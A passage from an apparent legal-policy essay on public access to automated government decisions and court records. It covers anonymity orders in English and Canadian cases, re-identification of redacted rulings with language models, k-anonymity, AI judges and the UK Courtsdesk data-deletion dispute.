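She also criticises the usual compromise, in which a judge orders the vendor to show its method to the defendant's lawyers and forbids them to share it. Dräger, which makes breath-testing machines, discloses its source code on these terms in any criminal case. When two defence experts presented a report on flaws in the code to a convention of drink-driving lawyers, many of whom had cases involving the same machine, the company accused them of defamation and of breaking the order. Lawyers who find a fault under such an order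 therefore cannot warn the next defendant's lawyers, who may have to find it again themselves. Disabled people in Idaho who were challenging how the state calculated their Medicaid budgets refused such a deal and insisted that the state show the method to everyone in the programme.

Most people in that position have good reason to accept the deal. They want their benefits or their freedom, and fighting for public access costs money and could expose their medical or criminal records. Bloch-Wehba, who represented the news organisation ProPublica in litigation over a DNA program, considers this the main reason to give outsiders their own right of access.

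### When a company does the government's work

Private firms own much of this software. Baranetsky (2019), in *Keeping the New Governors Accountable*, wants the First Amendment right of access to cover certain records and proceedings of technology companies that carry out or influence government functions. She points to Amazon's face-recognition tool, which state governments have used, and to Palantir's surveillance software, which served about 300 California cities. She argues that such companies have taken over some of the state's policing power without the duties of openness that come with it.

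The transit case gives her some help with contractors. If a city cannot avoid scrutiny by moving hearings from a court to an agency, there seems to be little reason to let it do so by moving them from the agency to a company. A judge could order the city to obtain the records from its contractor and release them, without making the company itself subject to the Constitution.

Baranetsky goes well beyond contractors and describes the largest technology companies as "quasi-sovereigns" because of their size and their hold on public life. But the First Amendment restrains governments, and power alone does not make a company a government. She also cites cases in which judges overrode commercial secrecy. In one, a grocery chain argued unsuccessfully that its business records should stay sealed because they might cause trouble in a future labour dispute. In another, Apple considered its internal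 deliberations highly confidential, and the judge ruled that this was not enough reason to hide them. The companies lost because the papers were in a court's files, where the public already had a claim to them. These cases show that a vendor's claim of secrecy is weak once a right of access exists, but they do not create a right to papers that never reached a court.

### Testing an automated benefit refusal

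Suppose an American state adopts the software from the English example, which refuses benefits over undeclared savings. No court in the cases above ruled on exactly this situation, so the following is a guess at how judges would reason.

Whether the right of access applies depends largely on how the process is described. If it is described as deciding a person's legal rights, a reporter can point to the Second Circuit's remark that formal agency hearings on individual rights have traditionally been open. If it is described as processing a claim form, there is no tradition of openness to cite, because clerks have always done that work at their desks. The second description seems more accurate. The transit ruling relied on twenty years of public hearings about the same offences, and the remark about agency hearings was not part of the decision. The state courts that excused a lack of history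 were dealing with steps towards a criminal trial, while most benefit refusals never lead to a hearing.

The reporter would have a stronger case if the software had replaced a public process. If New York let a program decide contested subway fines, the city could hardly claim that the process was new, since the program would be doing exactly what the criminal court did in 1966. Oddly, the American test makes it easy to challenge automation that ends public access, but may not cover automation of work that was always hidden, even when it affects people far more than a subway fine does.

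The reporter has a strong case on logic. The Supreme Court thought observers mattered more at a preliminary hearing because there was no jury, and here there is no human decision-maker either. A faulty rule can also repeat the same error in thousands of cases. Bloch-Wehba notes that people who believe software is already accurate and objective will see little for the public to improve, an objection that would not arise with a human judge. She answers that the promise of objectivity may be false and gives officials an excuse to disclaim responsibility. Openness would also let people test that promise.

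The state would reply that its software looks for fraud and so resembles an investigation more than a trial. Like a grand jury, it might stop working if suspects knew what it was looking for. That is a fair reason to keep the exact warning signs and thresholds secret, but not to hide error rates or the legal rule the program applies.

The benefit refusal probably meets the logic part of the test but not the experience part. The transit judges noted that the Supreme Court has never said how much weight each part carries. The *Detroit Free Press* judges favoured openness but still thought some tradition was necessary, because otherwise judges would be writing whatever laws they considered desirable. That is a serious objection to creating a constitutional right of access to a procedure that began last year.

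Even if the reporter won, a right to attend would be of little use when the decision takes a fraction of a second, so the reporter would need records. Judges have extended the American right to transcripts, docket sheets and plea agreements, but court proceedings produce those papers anyway. Bloch-Wehba acknowledges that neither the First Amendment nor the Freedom of Information Act makes an agency create a record it does not have. She also left machine learning, with its unreadable models, for later work.

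Privacy would be a further problem. The Supreme Court struck down a law that closed every courtroom while a child testified about a sexual offence, because it wanted a judge to consider each case separately. A benefits agency that issues 100,000 decisions a year can't hold a hearing about each claimant's privacy, so it would need a general rule for removing names and other identifying details. The state would have to persuade judges that such a rule restricts public access much less than closing a courtroom does.

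### A right that depends on someone asking

The Freedom of Information Act does not depend on tradition, but its exemption for confidential business information can limit its usefulness for benefit decisions. In 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use, so that a vendor no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. An Illinois court applying state law was more favorable to disclosure. It refused to treat records of how a county assessor's computer model valued homes as privileged deliberation, because they contained facts, not opinions.

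In a later essay, *Transparency's AI Problem*, Bloch-Wehba is more pessimistic about freedom-of-information law. She thinks automated government worsens the law's old weaknesses, including deference to private companies and the usual practice of releasing documents only after someone asks. She calls for continuing public oversight that is independent of vendors and represents the people the software affects.

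Baranetsky's earlier article offers a partial answer by treating access as the reform on which the others depend, because regulators, antitrust enforcement and duties of loyalty to users all work better when outsiders can find out what companies are doing. Another answer is to set the terms of disclosure before the government buys anything. Bloch-Wehba's 2020 article praises a draft bill in Washington State that would have required decision software to be open to outside audit and banned secrecy clauses from the contracts. Neither answer fully defends disclosure on request, since the first supports access in general and the second replaces requests with a standing duty. Unlike these statutes, a constitutional right could still override a legislature that exempts an agency's records from disclosure.

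The transit ruling is also less vulnerable to her criticism than it first appears. Nobody has to request access to a hearing, because hearings are open by default and the agency has to justify closing one. The weakness returns when there is no hearing and the public has a right only to documents.

Federal courts already resolve most cases without a trial. David Schulz, who represented The New York Times and other media companies supporting the NYCLU in the transit case, described the situation in October 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bring Judicial Transparency Into the Internet Age*. More than 97 percent of federal sentences in the 2023 fiscal year followed a guilty plea, and fewer than 1 percent of federal civil lawsuits reach trial, so most of what the public could observe is in the files. Yet nearly two-thirds of states still limit online access to criminal court records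 in some way, and the federal Tax Court lets only the parties read some filings online.

Many states adopted these limits when clerks copied paper files by hand and might publish a mistake or a private detail. Lawyers now file electronically and must remove certain private data themselves, so Schulz wants online access to be the default. States with these limits usually let lawyers open a criminal file from their offices, while the public has to read it on a terminal at the courthouse. A reporter who wanted to compare the risk scores in a hundred bail files would have to go there during opening hours and pay for printouts or photograph the screen page by page.

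## Anonymity orders and the re-identification of published judgments

Once court files are online, an employer or a neighbour can look up the people in them from home. Judges can protect someone by keeping their name out of the file and the news. English and Canadian judges usually decide this person by person, while courts in some other European countries routinely remove names. Neither method works if readers can still identify the person from the remaining details.

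### A name that was already in the news

In November 2024, lawyers for a boy suing Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board in Wales asked the High Court to keep his identity secret. He was born at one of the board's hospitals in 2012. He was starved of oxygen before and during the birth, which led to a brain haemorrhage and cerebral palsy, and he relies on other people for his daily needs. The board admitted negligence in 2016, and his mother sued on his behalf in 2023 for more than £10 million.

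By then his mother had spoken to a news organisation, and he had featured prominently in reports that criticised maternity care at the board's hospitals. The judge, Nicklin, who also chairs the Transparency and Open Justice Board, thought withholding the name was unnecessary because the boy was "likely to be readily identifiable, particularly in his local area". He also doubted that he had the power to restrict the press. A statute lets judges ban publication of a name they have withheld in court, but he saw no grounds for withholding this one. He followed a Supreme Court judge's 2017 remark that the common law gives courts no power to restrict reports of what happens in open court.

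The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in *PMC v A Local Health Board* (2025). Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts, read the cases since Scott as giving judges a limited common law power both to withhold a name and to ban its publication when strictly necessary in the interests of justice. Earlier publicity counts against such an order but does not rule it out. Vos thought an order necessary because the boy was extremely vulnerable and the lawsuit would link his name to a great deal of medical, family and financial detail. He warned that claimants with weaker evidence should not assume they would get the same result.

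The judges made the order in October 2025 under the title *PCM -v- Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board* (2025), which swaps two of the boy's initials. It withholds the names and addresses of the boy, his mother and his school. It applies only to future reports, so the old articles can stay online. Reporters may still describe the hospital's mistakes and any damages it pays. Outsiders can get the main court documents with the protected details removed, and anyone affected can give seven days' notice and ask the court to change the order. The order is on the judiciary's website, so observers can see what kind of information is missing.

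Vos had suggested that the order also cover other material likely to identify the family, but the final list does not include it. The published judgment still gives the boy's year of birth, his injury and the health board, so the order de-identifies his file without making it anonymous. Vos accepted that "jigsaw identification", where someone combines separate facts to work out a name, remained possible, but he did not think this was a reason to refuse the boy "a modicum of protection".

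### A murder trial and the surviving brother

Judges had previously relied on a method from the House of Lords' decision in *In re S (FC) (a child)* (2004). A nine-year-old boy had died of salt poisoning in a London hospital, and prosecutors charged his mother with murder. His younger brother's guardian asked the courts to stop newspapers from naming or picturing the mother and the dead boy. The newspapers had agreed not to mention the brother, but the family's surname would identify him. A child psychiatrist reported that the brother was coping well, but that prolonged publicity under the family's name would do him significant harm.

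The Lords refused the request. Lord Steyn set out four steps for cases in which the right to private life conflicts with freedom of expression:

1. Neither right automatically takes priority.
2. The judge looks closely at how important each right is on the facts of the case.
3. The judge considers the reasons for restricting each right.
4. The judge checks that the restriction on each is proportionate.

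Steyn combined this with a strong rule that the press may report everything that happens in a criminal court, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

In PMC, Vos explained that, because of later rulings, judges now start by giving open justice very substantial weight and allow anonymity only for a reason good enough to outweigh it. They still balance privacy against free expression, but only when deciding whether a restriction that is lawful and has a legitimate aim is also necessary.

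Hedley, the judge who first heard the younger brother's case, also objected that people who knew the boy would recognise him anyway. Vos faced much the same problem in PMC and still granted the order. They probably decided differently because the public stood to lose more in Hedley's case. He would have had to hide the identity of a woman on trial for murder in return for little protection, whereas the order in PMC withheld almost nothing from reporters except a name. Imperfect anonymity is worth having when observers lose little by it, and they would usually lose little if a benefit claimant's name were withheld.

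### Privacy that protects dignity

Canadian judges apply a test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021). Barry and Honey Sherman, a prominent Toronto couple, were found dead in their home in 2017, and police treated the deaths as homicides. The trustees of their estates persuaded a judge to seal the probate files, which showed who would inherit. Kevin Donovan, a *Toronto Star* reporter, and his newspaper challenged the sealing orders and won.

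Someone who asks a Canadian court to limit openness must show that openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest, that the order is necessary because no reasonable alternative would prevent that risk, and that the order's benefits outweigh its harm. A ban on publishing certain details, for example, can be a reasonable alternative to sealing a file because it restricts openness less.

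Justice Kasirer, who wrote the judgment, held that privacy counts as an important public interest only where it protects a person's dignity, meaning their control over what others know about the most intimate parts of their lives. Almost every lawsuit intrudes on somebody's privacy, so a general right to privacy would leave little of the open court rule. His examples of intimate information included stigmatised illnesses and jobs, sexual orientation, and having suffered a sexual assault. The probate files contained nothing of that kind. The trustees also feared for the safety of the heirs and others named in the files, but Kasirer thought they were speculating, because they had inferred the danger from the deaths alone.

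A disability claim would do much better under this test than a will. A charity that works on income security told the court that detailed information about someone's family and work history can be sensitive, and Kasirer noted this. Benefit files contain both, often along with a diagnosis. The test would not protect an official from embarrassment about a bad decision.

Kasirer also discussed "practical obscurity", the protection people used to have because a reader had to visit the courthouse to see their file. Judges must now assume that information may spread widely and that others will combine it with what they already know. Like Vos, he thought further publicity can do harm even when some people already know the facts.

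### Removing names by default

All these tests require a judge to study one person's circumstances, so they cannot supply the general rule that a benefits agency would need. English courts have a quicker procedure for settlements of children's injury claims, which a judge has to approve. Since a 2015 ruling, judges have normally granted the child anonymity at that stage without evidence of a specific danger, though the press can object. Nicklin thought this practice reversed the burden of proof. Vos disagreed, because a judge must still find the order strictly necessary, but he accepted a streamlined process for cases where the judge is likely to find that it is.

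Other European countries go further. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, compared their rules in *Open judicial data, AI, and transparency in the digital age* (2025), a webinar from the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu. French and Polish courts must de-identify rulings. In Sweden, that duty falls on the services that supply legal information. Ireland, Malta and the UK require de-identification in certain sensitive cases, such as those involving children or victims of sexual offences. Norwegian courts remove some names, though they are not legally required to. The EU's Court of Justice announced in 2018 that it would anonymise individuals in cases referred by national courts, such as CK's dispute over her credit score.

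Langford's comparison suggests that Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) overgeneralise when they write in *Anonymity at Risk?* that the GDPR made anonymised rulings mandatory across the EU.

A default rule of anonymity helps people who have no chance to ask for protection. Langford discusses a Spanish teacher whose colleague sued the regional government for failing to stop him harassing her. The judgment named him, although he had taken no part in the case and learned of it from a local newspaper. According to Langford, the European Court of Human Rights treats this as a possible breach of the right to private life, because the man could not have foreseen it and the Spanish court could have protected his identity. Benefit files also mention people who never applied for anything, such as former partners and landlords.

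A default rule should in principle make it easier to publish more, but somebody still has to remove the names. France has a general duty to put judgments online. Its courts issued about 3.9 million decisions a year, of which the public could read fewer than 15,000, according to figures from 2019 cited in *Online publication of court records* (Allard, Béziaud and Gambs, 2020). Nyffenegger and colleagues report that German courts published barely one percent of their rulings in 2021, and suggest that fear of liability for poor anonymisation may be part of the reason. An agency with the same duty might use the work of redaction as an excuse to publish very little.

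### What redaction leaves behind

Allard and colleagues collected French and Canadian rulings in which the redaction followed the rules and still failed. In a case about Real Madrid, the court cut the players' surnames to initials, but any football fan could identify "Zinedine Z." and "David B." In another case, a man sued Coca-Cola for selling a drink under his surname. The court replaced his surname with an X but left in the name of the drink, which revealed it.

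People who aren't famous can still be identified through their family. In a case about two small children, a youth court in Quebec replaced everyone's name with random letters. The ruling still revealed the children's years of birth, an aunt who would look after one of them, and half-siblings from each parent's earlier relationship. Someone could draw that family tree and look for a match on a social network. Allard and colleagues point out that whoever redacts a ruling has to find every clue, because an attacker needs only one that was missed.

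Swiss researchers have tested how easily outsiders can exploit such clues. In 2019, Vokinger and Mühlematter used the names of medicines to link court rulings with public information and identify companies involved. Another group, including Niklaus, took project numbers from rulings about government contracts and looked them up in the public database of tenders. Each attack depended on one kind of detail, so neither is much evidence of the risk to an ordinary litigant.

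Nyffenegger and colleagues then tried a general attack using the language models of 2023. They worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court because only the court knew the right answers. They gave several models 7,673 anonymized rulings from 2019 and asked them to identify the people involved. The best result was one correct identification, from small models trained on legal text. They tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on only 50 rulings, and it declined to guess. This may reflect OpenAI's privacy training more than a lack of ability.

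The researchers also tested the models on seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by laboriously comparing the text with newspaper reports. No model could name anyone from the ruling alone. The researchers then built a tool to search the relevant articles, mixed with about 1,000 unrelated ones, and gave the models the closest matches. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four, although each gave a full name only once. Both missed the two people whom the researchers had found easiest to identify.

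A larger experiment tested the models on the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with the names removed. GPT-4 had five guesses per biography and got at least part of the name right for 71 percent of them. This is an easy test, because the subjects are well known and a correct first name was enough. Still, it shows that the poor results on court rulings were due in large part to how little information the models had about the people involved.

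The researchers concluded that the risk was minimal for the vast majority of rulings at the time, but they expected it to grow as models gained access to search and other tools. Models can now search the web, so nobody has to assemble the newspaper articles by hand.

A more recent experiment, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), studies the matching itself. It divides identification into stages that can each run with or without a language model, so the researchers can measure how much the model contributes. They use this method to link pseudonymous online accounts to known people and to match pseudonymous profiles with one another. Court rulings contain different clues from social media posts, so the results do not give a new success rate for the Swiss test, but they do make the 2023 result a poor basis for promising anonymity today.

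### Hiding one person among several

For data in a table, *k-anonymity* is a simple measure of how exposed people are. Details such as age, postcode and gender don't name anyone, but together they often fit only one person, so they are called quasi-identifiers. A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* records. If *k* is 5, someone who knows a neighbour's quasi-identifiers still can't tell which of at least five records is the neighbour's.

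The following benefit decisions are invented. The quasi-identifiers are age band, town and diagnosis.

| Record | Age band | Town | Diagnosis | Broader category | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | Milford | Depression | Mental health | Refused |
| 2 | 30–39 | Milford | Depression | Mental health | Refused |
| 3 | 50–59 | Milford | Back pain | Physical | Paid |
| 4 | 50–59 | Milford | Back pain | Physical | Refused |
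| 5 | 50–59 | Norton | Back pain | Physical | Paid |
| 6 | 50–59 | Norton | Back pain | Physical | Refused |
| 7 | 50–59 | Norton | Multiple sclerosis | Physical | Refused |

Record 7 is the only one for a person in their fifties in Norton with multiple sclerosis. Anyone who knows such a person, and knows that they applied, learns that the department refused them. Because of this one record, *k* is 1 for the whole table.

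If the department publishes the broader category in place of the diagnosis, the smallest group has two people and *k* rises to 2. But readers can no longer check whether the software treats multiple sclerosis differently from back pain. Deleting record 7 would also raise *k* to 2, but observers would lose the most unusual case, and software may well make its worst mistakes on people unlike most of the others.

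Even a larger group may not protect people enough. Both people in their thirties in Milford were refused, so someone who knows that a friend is one of them learns that the friend was refused, without knowing which record is the friend's. The department also has to guess what outsiders already know. If it adds the date of each claim, the groups split up again. If the software uses hundreds of facts about each claimant, nearly every full record will be unique. A written ruling is even harder to protect, because any sentence in it might identify the person. K-anonymity is therefore useful for short tables of results but not for complete decision records.

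### France's ban on profiling judges

Published rulings can also identify the judges who made them. Some French judges asked for anonymity in 2017, when the country was preparing to open all its case law. Removing their names might not have been enough. Allard and colleagues note that software can recognise authors by their writing style, and that judges' patterns of decisions can also identify them.

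France's justice reform law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Judges' names normally stay in published rulings, so a reader can find out who rejected a particular asylum claim but may not compile a table of how often each judge rejects such claims. Langford lists a ban on profiling judges among the licence conditions he compared across several European countries.

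There are decent arguments for a restriction. Judges do not choose their cases, so a raw refusal rate can make a fair judge look harsh. Litigants might use predictions to seek out a sympathetic judge, and judges who know they are being ranked might decide cases with the ranking in mind. But comparing judges is also one of the most useful things an observer could do with their names, because it is how outsiders discover bias. The French law forbids this comparison while leaving the names public. A milder rule could have required anyone who publishes such figures to account for differences between the judges' cases.

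The arguments for protecting judges do not apply to software, which has no private life and cannot be intimidated. Comparing its decisions is one of the main reasons to publish them. A statute on automated decisions should therefore prevent departments and vendors from adding a "no profiling" clause to the terms of use.

Officials who approve the software's recommendations are in a position more like that of the judges. The department could replace each official's name with a code that stays the same from case to case. Observers could then see if an official almost never overrules the software, without learning who it is. The code would not hide much in an office of three people, for the same reason that record 7 is easy to find.

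### Separate access for readers and for data users

Allard and colleagues think that courts are trying to serve two groups with the same form of access. Lawyers, journalists and members of the public want to read individual rulings, while companies that build legal research and prediction tools want to process huge numbers of them but can often work with data extracted from the text. The researchers propose a separate form of access for each group.

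With "precise access", a user logs in, searches the collection and reads the full text of rulings, with the ordinary redactions. A limit on how many rulings each user can open makes it hard to copy the whole collection. With "massive access", users choose an analysis, the publisher runs it on its own server, and they receive statistics or other processed data instead of the rulings. The publisher adds random noise to limit what the results reveal about any one person (differential privacy). It also logs what each user has received, because several harmless answers can be revealing in combination, and refuses further requests once the user reaches a set limit.

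The researchers call this a "straw man" design, meaning a first draft for others to criticise, and they did not build or test it. They accept that redaction protects people poorly, so they rely on login and reading limits to recreate some of the practical obscurity of paper files. Those limits could stop a company from copying everything, but they do little against someone looking for one ruling, such as a jealous former partner, especially now that a language model can help match redacted text to a person.

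The separation would suit automated decisions well. A benefits department already holds much of its data in tables, so it could answer questions about refusal rates without extracting anything from prose. A reporter could ask whether refusals rose after a software update without seeing any claimant's file. The noise would matter little for a national total, but it could hide a fault that affected seven people in one town.

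Individual records would need tighter limits than Allard and colleagues propose for rulings, because court cases are normally public from the start, whereas benefit claimants have never had to appear in public. The department could give access to accredited journalists and researchers who agree not to identify anyone, much as family courts admit reporters to private hearings. Like the judges in PMC, the department should publish a list of what it withholds and let outsiders challenge it.

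Allard and colleagues also distinguish the facts of a case from the court's reasoning, which is not specific to the parties. A department could likewise publish a program's fixed rules without any claimant's details. A machine-learning score is harder to explain without such details, because an explanation of one person's score consists largely of facts about that person.

Nyffenegger and colleagues recommend that courts regularly try to re-identify the people in their own redacted rulings before publishing them, as companies hire hackers to test their security. A department could run the same test on a sample of its records, using a current language model with web access, and withhold from general release any type of record that fails.

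The log of what each user has read would need protection too. If the department kept it, officials could see which claimants' files a journalist had opened and guess what the story was about, so an independent body should hold it.

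## Convictions without a hearing and the Courtsdesk dispute

Under the Single Justice Procedure, which began in England and Wales in 2015, one magistrate decides minor criminal cases, such as speeding and littering, on paper and in private. Prosecutors brought 780,383 of these cases in 2024, according to the New Law Journal's *Single Justice Procedure labelled secretive and unfair* (2025). They make up two-thirds of magistrates' court cases. Defendants who plead not guilty can have an ordinary hearing, but the magistrate can convict people who never reply. The charity Transform Justice objects that prosecutors can send defendants the forms weeks or months after the incident.

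To an outsider, this looks very like an automated benefit refusal, except that a person reads the file. Nobody can see how carefully.

### Taking the magistrate out

The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows an "automatic online conviction" for minor offences that do not carry a prison sentence. If someone pleads guilty online and agrees to the procedure, the system convicts them and imposes a fixed penalty without a magistrate looking at the case. The plan dates back to a September 2016 consultation, to which the government replied in the Ministry of Justice's *Transforming our justice system*.

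The ministry promised that the procedure would be voluntary and that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", as Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’* reported. Secondary legislation would set the penalty for each offence in advance, and the system would add a victim surcharge, a standard sum for prosecution costs and sometimes compensation, such as an unpaid fare. The ministry's description of the sentencing is fair, and outsiders can check a published tariff more easily than a magistrate's discretion. But the conviction is still an automated decision, because nobody asks whether the person who clicked "guilty" had a defence. Kent Law Society worried that fare evasion might be the wrong kind of offence for this procedure.

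Observers would therefore need to know who pleads guilty and how often those pleas are mistaken. An earlier online system for motoring convictions set a poor precedent. In *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2021), a debate recorded in Hansard, Parliament's official record, an MP repeated Transform Justice's complaint that the public could not see the postal charges or the online form. There were also no public figures on how many people responded, how they pleaded or what penalties they received.

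It is unclear whether any court has yet convicted anyone under the 2022 procedure. If one does, reporters will have no sitting to attend and will presumably find only an entry in the court's register of results. Single Justice cases are not much more visible. Reporters can't watch the magistrate decide, so they depend on the lists of cases and registers of results that courts supply to the accredited press.

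### Would an AI judge count as a public hearing?

Salmon argues in *Locking the court doors?* that an AI judge could satisfy or defeat the right to a public hearing, depending on how the court is designed. The right comes from Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN committee that interprets the covenant expects trials to be oral and public in principle. It also expects courts to announce the time and place, make room for spectators and publish a judgment with the main findings, evidence and legal reasoning.

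Salmon imagines a court that infringes the right, in which the parties upload documents to a portal and an unseen AI judge decides the case. Salmon also imagines one that upholds it, in which the parties join a video hearing with spectators, and a simulated judge runs the proceedings and gives reasons.

The argument depends more on the procedure than on the judge. A human magistrate who decides on paper raises much the same problem as Salmon's portal. The main defence of the Single Justice Procedure is that the accused can ask for a hearing, but the public can't.

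The video court is also less open than it looks. Spectators who see a human judge question a witness are watching the person who will decide, but a simulated face may have no part in the decision, since the model could reach its result from the uploaded file before the hearing starts. The model's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones, as human officials' reasons can. Salmon wants AI whose reasoning people can follow.

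Explanations affect how people receive a ruling. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court using AI had decided against them. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* gives the averages on seven-point scales.

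| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to people feeling that the court respected them. The effect is large, but trust rose only to around the middle of the scale, and people in both explanation groups still leaned towards appealing.

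None of this shows that an explained ruling is more likely to be correct. If explanations lead people to drop good appeals as readily as bad ones, they remove a check on errors, and for a case decided on paper, an appeal may be the only way to get a public hearing. AI judges do make errors. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes tests of 20 models or set-ups as judges, in which skilled advocacy significantly swayed all of them. A person who lost because the other side argued better could still get a clear and respectful explanation, and might well accept it.

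### A searchable record of the magistrates' courts

Anyone checking 2,000 paper decisions a day has to do it in bulk. Courtsdesk, a small company co-founded by the former newspaper editor Enda Leahy, let journalists do this. In 2020 the company won £70,000, the largest grant from a fund for projects that might help the news business survive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *UK funding to shore up commercial viability of court reporting* (2020).

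Courtsdesk's trial began that June with HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts. In July 2021, HMCTS signed terms that extended the trial to March 2022 and agreed to email Courtsdesk the lists and registers for free (HMCTS, 2021). The lists gave each defendant's name, age, address and alleged offence, and usually a date of birth.

Courtsdesk could serve only accredited media. It could not pass the raw information to third parties other than its lawyers, and had to destroy that information and anything derived from it within six months unless HMCTS or the law provided otherwise. HMCTS could withhold data if it was concerned about how Courtsdesk would use it, and HMCTS alone would assess that concern.

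More than 1,500 journalists at 39 organisations came to use the service. They could search by keyword and follow a defendant from one hearing to the next, which the official system did not allow. This helped them find patterns that a reporter at a single hearing would miss. Parsonson (2026) writes in *What are they trying to hide?* that *The Times* used the service to show that violent criminals had gone for months without properly fitted electronic tags.

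Courtsdesk counted 1.6 million cases that courts heard without telling the press in advance. Half a million weekend cases went ahead without notice, and 17 courts that supplied results never published an advance list, according to Insurance Business' *Court data deletion order raises governance questions for insurers*.

These counts come from Courtsdesk itself, which had an interest in showing that reporters needed its product. Politicians also misquoted its best-known figure, that listings were accurate on 4.2 percent of sitting days. One MP told the Commons that 24 of every 25 cases were listed wrongly. That does not follow, because a day with hundreds of cases could presumably count as inaccurate because of a few wrong entries.

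The Justice Committee (2026), the group of MPs that oversees the ministry's work, wrote in a letter that the ministry itself had found the trial successful. In 2022 the committee recommended a single official portal for lists, results, reporting restrictions and court documents.

### The deletion order

The trial agreement ran out in March 2022, but Courtsdesk continued to receive the data. It sent HMCTS its report on the trial in September 2024, and in July 2025 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, approved a formal agreement. While they were working on a licence, HMCTS learned that Courtsdesk had tested a new feature with the help of an AI company. On 19 November 2025, HMCTS told Courtsdesk to stop receiving court data and to delete everything it held within a month.

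Sackman defended the order in the Commons on 10 February 2026. She said Courtsdesk had given the AI company details from at least 700 cases, potentially including the addresses and dates of birth of defendants and victims (Hansard, 2026). She said this broke the agreement and that Courtsdesk had admitted it. Accredited journalists follow professional codes and reporting restrictions, but she saw no such assurance with an AI company.

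Later that month, Sackman repeated the complaint about unauthorised sharing in a written answer, *Law Reporting* (Sackman, 2026). In another answer the same day, she said Courtsdesk had committed a second breach by keeping data beyond six months. She also objected to the word "archive", because the company held old listings and results, while the courts still had the actual case records.

Courtsdesk denies admitting any breach. In The Journal's *UK's Ministry of Justice orders deletion of court reporting database*, Leahy says the company hired the AI firm to test an idea. The contract barred the firm from passing the data on, training a model with it or using it for anything else, and the data was deleted every 24 hours. According to Parsonson, the experiment was meant to remove unnecessary details about victims, so it may have been intended to protect the people the minister was worried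 about.

The text of the agreement partly supports each side. Data protection law does not normally treat a contractor that handles data on a company's instructions as a third party, which helps Courtsdesk. But the agreement made an exception only for lawyers, which suggests that HMCTS meant to exclude contractors too. Courtsdesk's case looks weaker on the six-month limit, because it held 4.8 million records going back to 2020. Its best answer is that HMCTS approved the continued service dozens of times after the agreement expired, but approval of the service did not necessarily cover a five-year archive.

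Nobody independent had ruled on the sharing. Leahy said the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, had found it too minor for a referral. Sackman said the ministry's own data officer had advised her that it was too minor, that the ministry had not reported it to the regulator, and that she had asked for the matter to be reconsidered.

Courtsdesk considered asking a court to review the order. Leahy (2026), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Case*, puts the likely cost at up to £150,000, plus the government's costs if the company lost. Government lawyers also argued that Courtsdesk no longer had any contract or licence to rely on. Leahy found this hard to reconcile with a notice that accused Courtsdesk of breaching the same agreement. Both positions could just about be right if the terms were only conditions on which HMCTS chose to send data, but Courtsdesk would then have taken on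 duties without secure rights in return.

Courtsdesk decided to comply. On 18 February, the day before it planned to delete everything, the government asked it to wait and invited it to discuss a new licence. The archive was less secure than news reports suggested when they called this a withdrawal of the order. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that when an MP asked on 17 March for an assurance that the government would not force Courtsdesk to delete the archive later, Sackman did not give one and replied that Courtsdesk and others would be able to bid for new licences.

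### The licence that replaced it

Since 1 April 2026, anyone has been able to read all criminal court lists for free on an official website, the Court and Tribunal Hearings Service. Journalists and lawyers who log in get more detail. Sackman had hoped new licences for bulk use would be available in March, but applications opened on 15 July.

The new licence is free, and more than one organisation can hold it. Sackman had argued that it was unhealthy for a single company to have all the data, and she called the old agreement "too informal, too baggy and too loose". Applicants must now satisfy a panel chaired by a judge that their plans are lawful and consistent with open justice, data protection and judicial independence. They must also meet security standards and limits on how long they keep data. They may not share the data with large language models or let search engines index it, according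 to a summary of her letter in the Justice Committee's *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services* (2026).

HMCTS guidance (2026) requires a licence for "computational analysis", meaning processing on a scale that needs a machine. This includes using a program to scan or search the lists. Manual work needs no licence, however many records a person reads, so a newspaper could have ten interns do by hand what a reporter would need a licence to do with a short script. Manual work is slower, which gives the people named in the lists some protection, but the rule favours whoever can pay for the labour.

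The Law Gazette describes two types of licence under the scheme. An experimental licence lasts one year, and its holder may not release the resulting analysis or service to customers or the public. A transactional licence lasts three years and allows commercial products. Only an experimental licence is available for proposals that HMCTS considers high-risk, such as fully automated legal advice or profiling judges and other individuals.

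That last example could seriously hinder the press. A newspaper that wanted to compare how often different magistrates convict people who never replied might get permission to do the analysis but not to publish it. This would have much the same effect as the French ban on profiling judges, but without the threat of prison.

HMCTS was still revising its online material in August, when it added a link to its publishing policy (HMCTS, 2026). On 28 August, Parsonson wrote that journalists still could not access the Courtsdesk system, six months after the government had asked the company to wait.

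### Conditions on bulk access

Sackman told MPs that journalists could get the same information as before 2020. That was probably true of any one list, but reporters could no longer search across courts, which was how *The Times* found the missing tags. Similarly, a benefits department could answer every request for a single record without revealing a widespread fault in its software.

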